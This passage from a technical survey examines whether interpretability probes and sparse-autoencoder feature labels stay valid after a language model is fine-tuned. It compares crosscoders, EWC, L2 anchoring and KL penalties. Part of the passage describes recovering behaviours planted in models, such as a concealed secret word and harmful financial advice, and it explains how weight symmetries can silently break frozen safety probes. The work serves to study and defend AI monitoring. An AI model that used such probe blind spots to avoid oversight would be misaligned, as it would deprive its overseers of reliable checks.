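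The effect of a null step can't be removed by subtracting cosines. Suppose a feature has a cosine of 0.80 with its old direction after a real refit, and 0.82 after a null step. In a space with very many dimensions, two independent random turns are nearly at right angles to each other, so their cosines multiply. The part of the turn due to the model then has a cosine of about 0.80/0.82, or 0.98. This correction reduces the estimated turn from 37° to about 13°. The calculation is idealised, since real turns need not be independent, but it illustrates roughly how much the control can matter.

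An autoencoder that already reconstructs well may keep moving because its directions can take much longer to settle than its reconstruction error, according to Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*. In a small model trained on modular arithmetic, the autoencoder's reconstruction error stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the data), but the agreement between dictionaries from different random seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports an extreme case in autoencoders trained with little compute, where the reconstruction looked converged but the similarity between two dictionaries was within 1.5% of what random directions would give.

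Features that match by direction may also have different effects on the model's output. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same image model with different seeds and matched their features by direction. Li then removed a feature from the model, separately removed its match, and compared the effects on the output. Across three settings, the two removals had nearly the same effect for 12% to 70% of matched feature pairs. The image model was identical throughout, so further training caused none of these differences.

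### One dictionary for several checkpoints

A crosscoder avoids the refitting problem by learning a single dictionary for both models at once. On each input it takes the hidden states of the old and new models and computes one shared list of feature strengths. It then reconstructs each model's hidden state with that model's own directions:

old state ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

new state ≈ b′ + f₁d′₁ + f₂d′₂ + …

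The f's are the same in both lines, so d₁ and d′₁ represent the same feature in each model. If d₁ has shrunk to zero while d′₁ is long, the feature seems to exist only in the new model.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that many of these apparently new features are artifacts. Early crosscoders used a sparsity penalty equal to each feature's strength times the combined length of its base-model and chat-model directions. If a concept is present in the base model but weaker than in the chat model, this penalty can shrink its base direction to zero. The penalty also doesn't favor storing a shared concept as one entry. With strength f and directions of length 1, the penalty is f × (1 + 1) = 2f for one shared entry and f + f = 2f for separate base and chat entries. When the concept is split this way, the chat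 entry looks like something that chat training created.

Minder and colleagues trained such a crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Most of the 3,176 features that looked exclusive to the chat model were also present in the base model. An alternative, BatchTopK, keeps the strongest entries in each batch and sets the rest to zero. It largely fixed the problem, because splitting a concept into two entries then takes two places instead of one.

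They also tested whether the features affected behaviour. They added the contributions of the most chat-specific features to the base model's hidden states, passed the result through the chat model's later layers, and measured how far the resulting predictions still were from the real chat model's. With the BatchTopK crosscoder, the more chat-specific half of the features closed 50% of the gap over roughly the first nine tokens of a response, compared with 6% for the other half. But over whole responses, the part of the chat model's hidden states that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the difference in behaviour as the part it captured.

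Crosscoders have particular trouble with narrow fine-tuning, where the change is small and rare. They can use only a limited number of active entries, and these tend to go to frequent features shared by both models, which reduce the reconstruction error more. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) added a loss term that rewards reconstructing the difference between the two models' hidden states, and reserved 80% of the dictionary for that purpose. Kassem and colleagues tested it on ten models with planted behaviours, such as false beliefs about baking, a secret word to conceal, or harmful financial advice. They counted a success when a recovered feature fired on relevant text and changed the behaviour as expected when they turned it up or down. The method succeeded on all ten models, while older crosscoder designs succeeded on four to six.

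Kassem and colleagues ran a null test by giving the crosscoder two identical copies of a Llama model. They score each feature by how its length divides between the two models, with 0.5 meaning it is equally present in both. Every score fell between 0.492 and 0.506, and none of the features affected behaviour. This is reassuring because a loss that rewards finding differences might well have produced spurious ones.

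Amplifying the direction recovered for the models with harmful fine-tuning made the original model give harmful answers too. This fits the feature-drift account. The later layers already responded to the direction this way before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning mainly changed when the model used it.

However, a crosscoder can't confirm that account by itself. Both models share one list of strengths, so a single entry can't represent a feature that has the same direction in both models but now fires on different inputs. The crosscoder has to use a separate entry, as it would for an entirely new concept. Minder and colleagues list this as an open problem. It is a serious one for anyone maintaining old labels, since Galichin and colleagues found that this kind of change is common.

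The same idea extends to more than two models. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) uses crosscoders to follow each feature's direction as a model learns one task after another. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2026) follow features across snapshots of a model's original training and find that most start to form around the same point. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares two models with different architectures, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using 100 million pairs of matched tokens.

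*Learning to Read Out* (2026) compares three ways of applying dictionaries to the matrix in Pythia-160M that turns final hidden states into next-token predictions. A dictionary trained on the last checkpoint failed on early ones. Separate dictionaries for 32 checkpoints reconstructed each one well, but they needed many more active features, and their feature numbering did not carry over from one checkpoint to the next. A single dictionary spanning all the checkpoints kept the numbering consistent but required extra parameters for every checkpoint.

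That shared numbering covers only the checkpoints available when the crosscoder was trained. A developer who trains the model further has to fit a new crosscoder and label its features again. Kassem and colleagues used about 200 million tokens to train each crosscoder.

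## What do penalties on weight changes preserve?

If a model's weights never moved, every old probe and feature label would keep working. The simplest anchor approximates this by penalising the squared change in each weight:

total loss = task loss + (λ/2) Σ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is the current value of weight i, θᵢ* is its value in the reference model, and the sum runs over all the weights. Researchers often call this penalty L2 anchoring. It compares the weights directly, so it needs no anchor data, which helps a developer who can't predict which prompts a probe will be used on.

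Weight decay, a routine part of training language models, has the same form with zero in place of θᵢ*, so it pulls the weights away from the checkpoint and towards zero.

L2 anchoring penalises changes to all weights equally, even though some weights can move a long way with little effect on the model, while small changes to others do a lot of damage. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits whose pixels had been shuffled in a fixed way, then trained it on the same digits with a different shuffle. With L2 anchoring, the network forgot much less of the first task but couldn't learn the second one properly.

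### Elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) gives each weight its own stiffness. Kirkpatrick and colleagues derive it by treating training as a search for the most probable weights given the data. Suppose the data consist of an old part A and a new part B, independent of each other. Bayes' rule then gives

log p(θ | A, B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) + constant

The first term on the right is the task loss on B with its sign reversed. The second contains everything that the old data imply about the weights. If we knew this term exactly, we could train on B alone and get the same answer as training on both parts.

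Nobody can compute the second term for a real network, so EWC approximates p(θ | A) as a Gaussian (a bell curve) centred on the old weights, with each weight independent of the others. The logarithm of a Gaussian is quadratic:

log p(θ | A) ≈ −½ Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)² + constant

Fᵢ is large when the old data pin weight i down tightly. Reversing the signs and adding a strength λ gives the loss that EWC minimises:

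total loss = task loss on B + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

For Fᵢ, Kirkpatrick and colleagues use the diagonal of the Fisher information, which measures how strongly a small change in each weight alters the model's output distribution:

Fᵢ = average of (∂ log p(y | x, θ) / ∂θᵢ)², evaluated at θ = θ*

The average is over old inputs x and outputs y drawn from the old model's predictions. Near a minimum of the old loss, Fᵢ equals the curvature of that loss along weight i. It is also the local curvature of the KL divergence between the two models' outputs.

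To see the effect of F, suppose a model has two weights, both equal to 1 at the old checkpoint, with F = (10, 0.1) and λ = 1. The new task loss is ½(θ₁² + θ₂²), which on its own would send both weights to 0. Setting the derivative of the total loss to zero gives θᵢ = Fᵢ/(1 + Fᵢ), so the weights end at about (0.91, 0.09). If both weights had F = 1, they would end at (0.5, 0.5).

Under the Gaussian approximation, the old loss rises by ½ Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − 1)², which is 0.08 with EWC and 1.26 with equal weighting. However, the new loss is higher with EWC, at 0.42 compared with 0.25. To protect the old task as well as EWC does, equal weighting would need a much stronger penalty, which would keep both weights at 0.87 and raise the new loss to 0.76.

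EWC can lower a frozen probe's score more than equal weighting does. Suppose that on some input the hidden state is (θ₁, θ₂), and the probe reads the second entry. Its score falls from 1 to 0.09 with EWC, but only to 0.5 with equal weighting. The old outputs barely depended on θ₂, so EWC let it move almost freely.

F measures how important each weight is to the model's outputs, so a concept that the model represents but seldom uses on the old data gets little protection. The inputs used to estimate F therefore matter, as anchor data does for other penalties. A developer could instead measure importance by the derivatives of a probe's score, but would have to do so for every concept worth keeping.

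### Errors in the importance estimate

F can also be a poor guide to how weight changes affect the outputs. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained an agent on the Atari game Breakout and added random noise to its weights. Noise that was larger on weights with low F did less damage than noise of equal size on every weight, so F carries some useful information. But noise confined to weights that should have had no effect according to F did just as much damage as the noise scaled by F. They conclude that their method is overconfident about which weights are unimportant. This may partly explain why an agent trained with EWC on ten games in sequence learned several of them but fell short of ten separately trained agents.

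One reason for the overconfidence is that F describes only small changes around the old weights. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (Liu and Chang, 2026) shows how this can make an important weight look unimportant when the old model is confident. Suppose a two-class classifier gives the correct class probability p, and a weight acts on the score through an input x. If we compute F from the correct label, as many implementations do, this example contributes (1 − p)²x² to the weight's importance. That is 0.25x² at p = 0.5 but 0.0001x² at p = 0.99, so the weight looks 2,500 times less important, even though the model may rely on it to get the answer right.

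The small value is correct for tiny changes in the weight, which have almost no effect on a prediction that is already near certainty, but new training makes large changes. Using the correct label also makes the problem worse. The definition requires averaging over the model's own predictions, which gives p(1 − p)x², or 0.0099x² at p = 0.99.

To fix this, Liu and Chang reverse the signs of the model's scores while computing F. The correct class then has probability 0.01 instead of 0.99, and the contribution becomes 0.98x². The result is no longer an estimate of curvature, so the Bayesian derivation doesn't justify it, but it worked well in their tests. After training on four tasks that combine images and text, a model using ordinary EWC had lost 91% of the accuracy it gained on the second task, while one using the modified version had lost 27%. Accuracy on the final task was almost identical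 (59.3% and 59.4%), so the better retention didn't reduce learning there. However, the modified version still lost half of what it had gained on the first task.

Implementations of EWC compute F in different ways, often without describing how. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compares five of them. Some popular libraries sum the gradients of a batch of examples before squaring, which lets gradients with opposite signs cancel. For example, gradients of 3 and −3 sum to zero, even though each has a square of 9.

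On a set of five image-classification tasks, computing F exactly gave 84.9% accuracy, and computing it exactly on only 500 examples gave 84.6%. The three cruder versions gave 83.3–83.8%, and training without a penalty gave 69.5%. So almost any version of F was much better than no penalty, provided λ was tuned for it. On an easier set of tasks, the best λ for the batched version was orders of magnitude larger than for the exact one. A developer who copies λ from a paper therefore also needs to copy its way of computing F.

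### Tests on language models

Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas (2025), in *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2*, applied EWC to the continued pretraining of the 2-billion-parameter language model Gemma 2. They trained all the weights on Lithuanian web text and estimated F from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in English. They ran the training six times, with λ ranging from 0 to 10¹².

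Without the penalty (λ = 0), accuracy on language-understanding benchmarks fell sharply, often below that of the original model. EWC prevented this loss on all seven English benchmarks and improved accuracy on the Lithuanian versions of five. The model kept its mathematical ability only when λ was above 10⁶. At λ = 10¹², its accuracy was nearly the same as before training, which suggests that its weights had hardly changed.

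These results show that EWC can preserve behaviour in a language model without its original training data. They don't show how much of the benefit comes from F, because Šliogeris and colleagues did not compare EWC with L2 anchoring or any other method. They also computed F from MMLU, one of the seven benchmarks. Since they measured only accuracy and text quality, we don't know whether a probe fitted to the original Gemma would still work after the continued training.

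*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) adapts EWC by treating safety training as the old task and fine-tuning on harmless or poisoned data as the new one. The aim is again to preserve behaviour.

### Behaviour changes first, representations later

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured a model's behaviour and representations while pulling its weights back towards their old values. They used an artificial language, so they knew exactly which concepts the model had to represent.

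Each sentence in the language starts as a single symbol. A rule replaces it with a pair of symbols, each of those is replaced in the same way, and after four rounds there are 16 tokens. Each level has 24 possible symbols. In the main experiments, any of six pairs can replace a given symbol, so the pairs work like synonyms. No two symbols share a pair, so a reader who knows the rules can always recover the hidden symbols from the tokens.

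Luo and colleagues trained small transformers (12.6 million parameters) on this language. They then deleted three of the six pairs for every symbol and fine-tuned the models on sentences that used only the remaining three. Nothing in the fine-tuning data explicitly penalised the deleted rules.

To measure behaviour, the researchers had the model write sentences and counted how often it used a deleted rule. To measure representations, they replaced one pair in a sentence with a deleted synonym and checked how similar the hidden states were before and after the replacement. They also trained a linear probe to identify a hidden symbol in sentences that used the surviving rules, then tested it on sentences where a deleted rule expressed the same symbol. High accuracy on this test means the model still represents the deleted pair as a synonym of the others.

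The model's use of deleted rules fell quickly from one half to almost nothing, but its representations of those rules began to break down only after orders of magnitude more training steps.

In the meantime the model could still interpret the deleted rules. Given the first half of a sentence written partly with them, it usually recognised the symbol they expressed and wrote a second half that fitted, but it used almost entirely surviving rules to do so. Much later, when the representations broke down, it began to write second halves that did not fit.

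The two changes also depended differently on the learning rate η, which sets the size of each training step. The time until suppression was proportional to 1/η, and the time until the representations broke down was proportional to 1/η². Tripling the learning rate therefore cut the time until suppression to a third and the time until breakdown to a ninth.

Luo and colleagues explain this by the difference between steady movement in one direction and a random walk. Their optimiser, Adam, rescales each update so that a weight moves by roughly η per step. After t steps, the weight has moved about ηt if the steps all point the same way, but only about η√t if their directions are random. Reaching a distance d therefore takes about d/η steps in the first case and (d/η)² in the second. On this account, a consistent gradient suppresses the behaviour, and accumulated noise in the updates later erodes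 the representation.

A second experiment supports the explanation. The researchers changed the loss so that it stopped lowering the probability of tokens that were already very unlikely. The use of deleted rules then levelled off at a low rate instead of continuing to fall, but the representations broke down on the same schedule as before, so continued suppression did not cause the breakdown.

The test of anchoring is in an appendix. After each Adam update, Luo and colleagues moved every weight a small fraction of the way back to its pretrained value:

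θ ← θ + ηλ(θ* − θ)

L2 anchoring with the same penalty strength for almost all weights (the gains of the normalisation layers were exempt) left the suppression of deleted rules essentially unchanged. But it stopped the weights from drifting ever further away, and when the penalty was strong enough, probe accuracy stayed close to 100% for the whole run. The weakest penalty only delayed the drop in accuracy. Weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, also left suppression unchanged, but it made the representations break down sooner when it was strong enough to outpace the noise.

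An idealised calculation shows why the pull can limit random drift while barely restricting consistent changes. Suppose the learning rate η is 0.0001 and the pull strength λ is 1. A weight that Adam pushes in the same direction at every step stops moving when the pull matches the push, at a distance of 1/λ, or 1, from its checkpoint value. A weight that takes random steps of the same size settles at a typical distance of √(η/2λ), or about 0.007. The pull also takes about 1/(ηλ), or 10,000, steps to have its full effect.

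A much stronger pull would presumably interfere with suppression too, but in every run Luo and colleagues report, suppression finished long before the pull could have its full effect. The way they applied the pull may also matter. If a developer adds the penalty to the loss instead, Adam rescales the penalty's gradient together with the task gradient, so the same λ can have a different effect.

This is the clearest evidence so far that anchoring weights can preserve a representation, and it also shows that a model's behaviour can change even when the representation is preserved.

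This result is weaker evidence that a frozen probe would keep working. Luo and colleagues trained a new probe at each checkpoint, and their similarity measure compares two inputs within the same model. Probe accuracy and similarity could both stay high even if the whole space of hidden states rotated, which could break a frozen probe. Such a rotation seems less likely when the weights stay close to their old values, but the experiment doesn't rule it out. The fine-tuning data also contained nothing new to learn, so the experiment provides little evidence about how much anchoring interferes with learning. When the researchers replaced the rules at one level with new ones, the models forgot and relearned through a different, slower process, but the researchers did not test anchoring in that setting.

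A model trained on natural language also suppressed an ability before losing it. Luo and colleagues trained a model with 34 million parameters on documents that switched at random between English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model stopped writing French long before step 100. Its representations of French sentences started to resemble those of the same sentences with the words shuffled only after about step 100. This resemblance is a sign that the model was losing the sentences' meaning.

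Relearning followed the same pattern. If the researchers reintroduced French before the representations deteriorated, the model recovered it almost immediately. If they waited until step 1,000, the model took nearly as long to relearn French as a model that had never seen it. They found a similar separation with English and Turkish, and in limited cases when they fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, a larger open model, to use one style of code formatting.

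The slow change may not be very slow in practice. At the bilingual model's batch size, 100 steps is only about 3.3 million tokens, a small amount of further training. Luo and colleagues ran the anchoring test only on the artificial language, so it would be useful to repeat it on the bilingual model.

### Protecting the dominant directions

L2 anchoring restricts every weight, and EWC requires an estimate of F for every weight. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes using the structure of the old weight matrices to decide what to protect, which takes less computation than estimating F.

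A singular value decomposition describes a matrix as a list of input directions, each paired with an output direction and a gain. An input along the first direction comes out along its partner, multiplied by the gain, and so on down the list. The method takes the k pairs with the largest gains and penalises changes in how the matrix maps those k input directions to those k output directions:

penalty = λ‖Uᵀ(W − W*)V‖²

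W is the current matrix, W* is the old one, and the columns of U and V are the chosen output and input directions. The double bars here mean the sum of squared entries. With k = 0 the penalty disappears, and with k at its maximum it becomes L2 anchoring.

The case for protecting these directions is that the old model's outputs are especially sensitive to them. In the first attention layer of three models, the protected block contained about 5% of the matrix's entries but accounted for about 20% of the squared gradients that make up the Fisher information. That is four times its proportional share, but about 80% still lies outside the block.

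Despite its name, the method also does not penalize some rotations. For example, with k = 1, a 2 × 2 matrix might multiply the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1. If training changes its output for the input (1, 0) from (10, 0) to (10, 1), the main output direction turns by about 6°, but the penalty is zero because the 10 has not changed. The output of a probe that reads the second coordinate goes from 0 to 1. In the experiments, the leading output directions rotated less than under ordinary fine-tuning, so the penalty helps in practice even though it does not rule out this kind of change.

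Llama and Qwen models were fine-tuned on mathematics problems, then tested on mathematics and on six other benchmarks covering general knowledge, instruction-following and safety. The table gives average scores for two of the models, with k = 768 for the rotation-preserving method.

| Training | Llama 8B, maths | Llama 8B, other | Qwen 7B, maths | Qwen 7B, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 17.6 | 40.6 | 36.5 | 55.3 |
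| Ordinary fine-tuning | 25.7 | 41.6 | 37.8 | 51.1 |
| Rotation-preserving | 26.0 | 45.2 | 39.2 | 53.2 |
| L2 anchoring | 18.2 | 41.1 | 37.1 | 55.2 |

L2 anchoring kept Qwen's other abilities almost intact, but the Llama model learned hardly any mathematics with it. With the rotation-preserving penalty, the models learned at least as much as with ordinary fine-tuning, and the penalty prevented about half of Qwen's losses. The comparison is not quite fair, because the sweep varied k but not λ, and L2 anchoring might have done better with a smaller λ.

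Llama's apparent gain on the other benchmarks also depends on how many answers the evaluation samples. The table uses one answer per question. With four answers, the rotation-preserving method scored 43.4 and ordinary fine-tuning 43.3. For Qwen 7B, the advantage shrank from 2.0 points to 0.8. A smaller Qwen model lost 6.2 points under ordinary fine-tuning and 4.6 with the penalty.

The method used only 6% more GPU time than ordinary fine-tuning, while L2 anchoring used 11% more. However, the method's peak memory use was 63% higher than that of ordinary fine-tuning.

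The paper also averaged each model's hidden states on each benchmark and plotted how far the averages had moved from the original model's. The averages for the rotation-preserving models were among the closest to the original. This is encouraging for someone who wants to keep using a probe trained on the original model, but an average can stay the same while the hidden states for individual inputs change. If the hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts swapped places, the average over equal numbers of each wouldn't change, but the probe would get every prompt wrong. The experiments did not test whether a frozen probe still worked.

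Any weight penalty loose enough to permit new learning leaves room for some hidden states to change. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues on theoretical grounds that constraining either weights or activations alone can't guarantee that safety behaviour survives fine-tuning. Its method therefore restricts weight updates to protect safety and adds a penalty on the safety-related features of a sparse autoencoder. Across four language models, this method gave the lowest harmfulness scores of those compared, with little loss of accuracy on the new tasks.

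## What do penalties on output changes preserve?

Penalties on weights limit changes in behaviour only indirectly. A developer who cares mainly about behaviour can leave the weights free and penalise changes in the model's predictions instead. The usual choice is a KL penalty on the next-token probabilities. For two distributions P and Q over the vocabulary,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(z) log [P(z)/Q(z)]

where the sum runs over all tokens z. It is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise.

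The main overhead is running the reference model on every batch. This takes little extra memory with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small add-on matrices. Kaczér and colleagues point out that switching off these matrices recovers the reference model, so there is no need to store a second copy.

### The two directions of KL

KL is not symmetric, and it weights each token by its probability under the first distribution. Suppose the reference model gives two next words a probability of 50% each, and training changes these to 99% and 1%. KL(current‖reference) is then 0.64, while KL(reference‖current) is 1.61. If training instead moves the probabilities from 99% and 1% to 50% each, the two values swap.

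So KL(reference‖current) penalizes the model more when it stops producing outputs the reference model would produce, and KL(current‖reference) penalizes it more when it starts producing outputs the reference model rarely would. If the model in the first example never used the second word again, KL(current‖reference) would rise only to 0.69, while KL(reference‖current) would be infinite. Similarly, Luo and colleagues' models stopped using half of the synonyms they had learned in an artificial language.

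In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes answers, a second model trained on human judgements scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. RLHF normally uses the direction KL(current‖reference), which the developer can estimate by averaging log(current/reference) over the answers because the current model wrote them. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (Elcock, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same direction both for reinforcement learning on automatically checked problems and for supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns from written solutions.

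Distillation, in which a "student" network learns to match the probabilities of a "teacher", usually uses KL(teacher‖student). Li and Hoiem turned distillation into a form of anchoring in 2016 with Learning without Forgetting, which records an image classifier's outputs on the new task's images before training, then trains the network to keep producing them. It needs no data from the old task. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, apply this to language models, using a frozen copy of the model as the teacher, and call it self-distillation.

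### The link to Fisher information

For small weight changes, a KL penalty is close to a penalty on weights:

KL ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ

Here Δ is the list of weight changes and F is the full Fisher information matrix at the reference model. KL reaches its minimum of zero at Δ = 0, so its slope there is zero and its leading term is quadratic, with curvature F. Both directions of KL have the same curvature there, so the choice between them matters only for larger changes.

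For example, suppose a model has one weight θ and answers "yes" with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At θ = 0, this probability is 0.5 and F is 0.25. If θ moves to 0.2, the formula and both directions of KL all give 0.005. If θ moves to 4, the formula gives 2, but KL(reference‖current) is 1.33 and KL(current‖reference) is 0.60.

EWC uses the same approximation but keeps only the diagonal of F. Suppose a model's output depends only on θ₁ + θ₂, and every entry of F is 1. Raising θ₁ by 1 and lowering θ₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so KL is zero, but the EWC penalty (with λ = 1) is ½(1 + 1) = 1. EWC therefore penalizes some changes that don't affect outputs. A KL penalty allows these changes, which leaves more room for learning but also for hidden states to move.

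### What a fixed KL budget leaves open

Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-Constrained Optimization*, ask how much a model can improve on a task if its KL from the reference model must stay within a limit δ. For small weight changes Δ, the problem is to minimise gᵀΔ subject to ΔᵀFΔ ≤ 2δ, where g is the gradient of the task loss. The best Δ is proportional to −F⁻¹g, which favours changes that help the task a lot and affect other outputs little. Suppose two weights reduce the task loss equally fast but have F values of 4 and 1. For the same KL, moving only the weight with F = 1 gives twice the improvement of moving only the weight with F = 4.

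The budget limits how far the model moves but not in which direction. To test how much direction matters, Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 2.8 million translation pairs covering more than 100 languages, and varied which weights could change. The table shows how scores changed from the original model in three runs that ended at nearly the same KL. General ability is the average score on mathematics, programming and reasoning tests, where the original model scored 42.2.

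| Trained weights | KL | Translation out of four main languages | Translation into them | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA add-ons | 0.11 | −6.3 | −4.9 | −7.7 |
| Bottom 16 layers | 0.10 | −10.0 | −8.8 | −3.1 |
| Bottom 4 layers, then top 8 | 0.12 | +3.3 | +2.3 | +0.1 |

The claim in the paper's subtitle that only direction matters goes too far, because in the paper's experiments on science questions, the best choice of layers depended on the size of the budget. It's also unclear whether the small-change formula still holds at a KL of 0.1. But the table shows that average KL is a poor guide to what has changed, since a model with an average KL of about 0.1 may have lost nearly eight points of general ability or none.

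Strengthening the KL penalty reduced the drop in general ability from 23.6 points to 3.4 across the three strengths tested. But translation stayed slightly below the original model's level at every strength, so the penalty did not lead training to an update that improved it.

### Changes that leave every output the same

Rescaling a single hidden unit, like swapping two, can break a probe without affecting a KL penalty. Suppose a ReLU unit, which passes on its input if it is positive and otherwise gives zero, has an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 4. An input of 3 produces an activation of 3, which adds 12 to the next layer. If we double the incoming weight and halve the outgoing one, the activation becomes 6, but the unit still adds 6 × 2 = 12.

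The same is true for every input, so KL is zero regardless of the anchor data, the direction or the value of λ. But a probe that flags activations above 5 now flags this input, which it didn't before.

The task loss doesn't favor changing the weights from 1 and 4 to 2 and 2, but weight decay does, because the sum of squared weights falls from 1² + 4² = 17 to 2² + 2² = 8. The KL penalty won't oppose this change, but L2 anchoring would, because both weights move away from their old values.

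Most current language models don't use ReLU units, but transformers have comparable symmetries:

- In Llama-style models, each layer rescales the hidden state to a standard size before using it, then adds its result to the unscaled version. If the input embeddings and everything the layers add double in size, every hidden state doubles and the outputs stay the same (apart from a tiny constant in the rescaling, and provided the output embeddings are separate).
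- The hidden states can also rotate, if every matrix that reads from them or writes to them rotates to match. The rescaling step's own coefficients have to move into the neighbouring matrices first.
- An attention head compares "query" and "key" vectors by their dot product, so doubling one and halving the other changes nothing. Some models, including Qwen3, normalise these vectors, which removes this freedom. A head's "value" vectors can undergo any invertible linear map that its output matrix reverses.
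- In the gated units that Llama uses, one part of the unit is linear, so it can double while the outgoing weights halve.

Doubling every hidden state would double w·h in a probe's score. This would leave AUC unchanged but make the old threshold wrong, the kind of failure Shire and Kim found. However, fine-tuning seems unlikely to produce a large rescaling like this by chance, because nearly all of the model's matrices would have to change together. Changes inside a single head or unit need much less coordination.

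*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) starts from a known result about the last hidden state, just before the model computes its predictions. If two models give identical probabilities on every input, their last hidden states differ only by an invertible linear map, provided the hidden states and output vectors vary in every dimension. A linear probe could undo this map only if it were retrained.

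The map depends only on the two models' output matrices. If the developer freezes the output matrix during fine-tuning, identical outputs therefore imply identical last hidden states (measured after the final rescaling). A developer whose probe reads that layer can easily combine this freeze with a KL penalty.

Real models' outputs only match approximately, though, and Nielsen and colleagues prove that a small KL doesn't guarantee that the models' hidden states are even roughly linearly related. In their construction, each label has an output vector, and the hidden states for that label cluster near it. A second model has the same clusters in a different arrangement, so the "truck" cluster might have different neighbours. If the output vectors are long, both models give almost all the probability to the same labels, and KL is close to zero. In a simulation, making the vectors six times longer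 cut KL from 0.89 to 0.0001. The average canonical correlation between the two sets of hidden states, which is 1 if they are related by an invertible linear map, stayed at about 0.001 or below.

This can happen because KL gives little weight to unlikely tokens, whose relative probabilities carry much of the information about the arrangement. Nielsen and colleagues define a distance between log-probabilities, including those of unlikely tokens, and prove that it does limit how much the representations can differ. But their bound is informative only when the distance is below 1/(2M), where M is the length of the hidden state. For Llama-3.1-8B, this threshold is about 0.0001.

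They also trained pairs of image classifiers that arranged their classes differently, but the KL between the two models in their main example was about 1.1, so the outputs weren't nearly identical. Those models also started from different random weights, whereas a fine-tuned model starts with the reference model's arrangement, and training may create little pressure to change it. It is still an open problem what the outputs determine about layers before the last.

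### Hidden states under an output penalty

In the available experiments, KL penalties tend to stabilize hidden states, although the theory shows how this could fail. Elcock and colleagues fine-tuned two 3-billion-parameter models, one Qwen and one Llama, on solutions to mathematics or programming problems. They varied the strength of the KL penalty, β, and compared the fine-tuned models with the originals on measures such as refusal, truthfulness and sycophancy, making 112 comparisons at each strength. The last column gives the number of changes that a statistical test with a five-point margin classed as real shifts.

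| β | Average change (percentage points) | Shifts, out of 112 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.68 | 32 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 | 33 |
| 0.10 | 3.80 | 27 |
| 0.50 | 2.29 | 13 |

The penalty reduced improvements as well as damage, since it pulls the model back towards the reference either way.

Elcock and colleagues averaged the hidden states for inputs with a concept and for inputs without it, then measured the distance between the two averages. In the Qwen model trained on mathematics, the distance for refusal was 87% of its original value at β = 0.05 and 92% with a stronger penalty. This difference is small, and each figure comes from a single training run. The researchers also computed new averages for each model, so the measurement doesn't test a frozen probe. If the line between the two averages turned by 90° without changing length, the distance would still be 100% of its original value, but a probe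 along the old line would detect nothing.

Across the trained models, changes in these distances correlated with changes in behaviour, with absolute correlations between 0.57 and 0.95. During fine-tuning without a penalty, however, some behaviours, such as sycophancy, got worse and then partly recovered, while the hidden states kept moving away from the original model's. Outputs can therefore move back towards the reference model's without the hidden states doing the same.

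Across four models, reinforcement learning changed behaviour by 1.5 points on average, compared with 5.0 for ordinary fine-tuning. This difference is hard to attribute to the KL penalty, because its coefficient was only 0.005. Reinforcement learning also used a lower learning rate and fewer training steps, and it trained the model on its own answers.

Kaplan and colleagues found a larger effect on hidden states. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B the countries of 10,000 invented places, whose names combined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Learning these places made the model forget the countries of some real ones. For real places outside the training data, they took the hidden state at the end of the name, at layer 14 of 28. They measured its drift as one minus its cosine similarity to the original model's hidden state.

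Ordinary fine-tuning produced drift of about 11%, and self-distillation about 5%. Drift was also about 5% without any penalty when the invented places had random codes for names. In all three cases the first 5% appeared within one epoch, as the model learned the question format. Kaplan and colleagues normally freeze the teacher only after such a first stage, so the penalty seems to have prevented almost all the drift it could have. It also kept the real places in a similar arrangement, with the cosines between pairs changing by about 0.02 on average, compared with 0.07 under ordinary fine-tuning.

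A drift of 5% is still substantial for a probe fitted on the original model, since it corresponds to an angle of about 18°, compared with 27° for a drift of 11%. Using the original model as the teacher could address this, but in a related experiment it slowed learning and gave the worst retention of known facts of any starting point tested. It may be better to fit the probe on the teacher.

Penalties on weights did much less to prevent forgetting. In that related experiment, Kaplan and colleagues trained the same model on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it didn't, then tested it on other facts it had known. Its accuracy on those other facts peaked at about 93% early in training.

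| Method | Other known facts, final accuracy | New facts, final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| L2 anchoring | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| EWC | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |

EWC was at some disadvantage because the original training data weren't available, so the researchers estimated F from a sample of the known facts.

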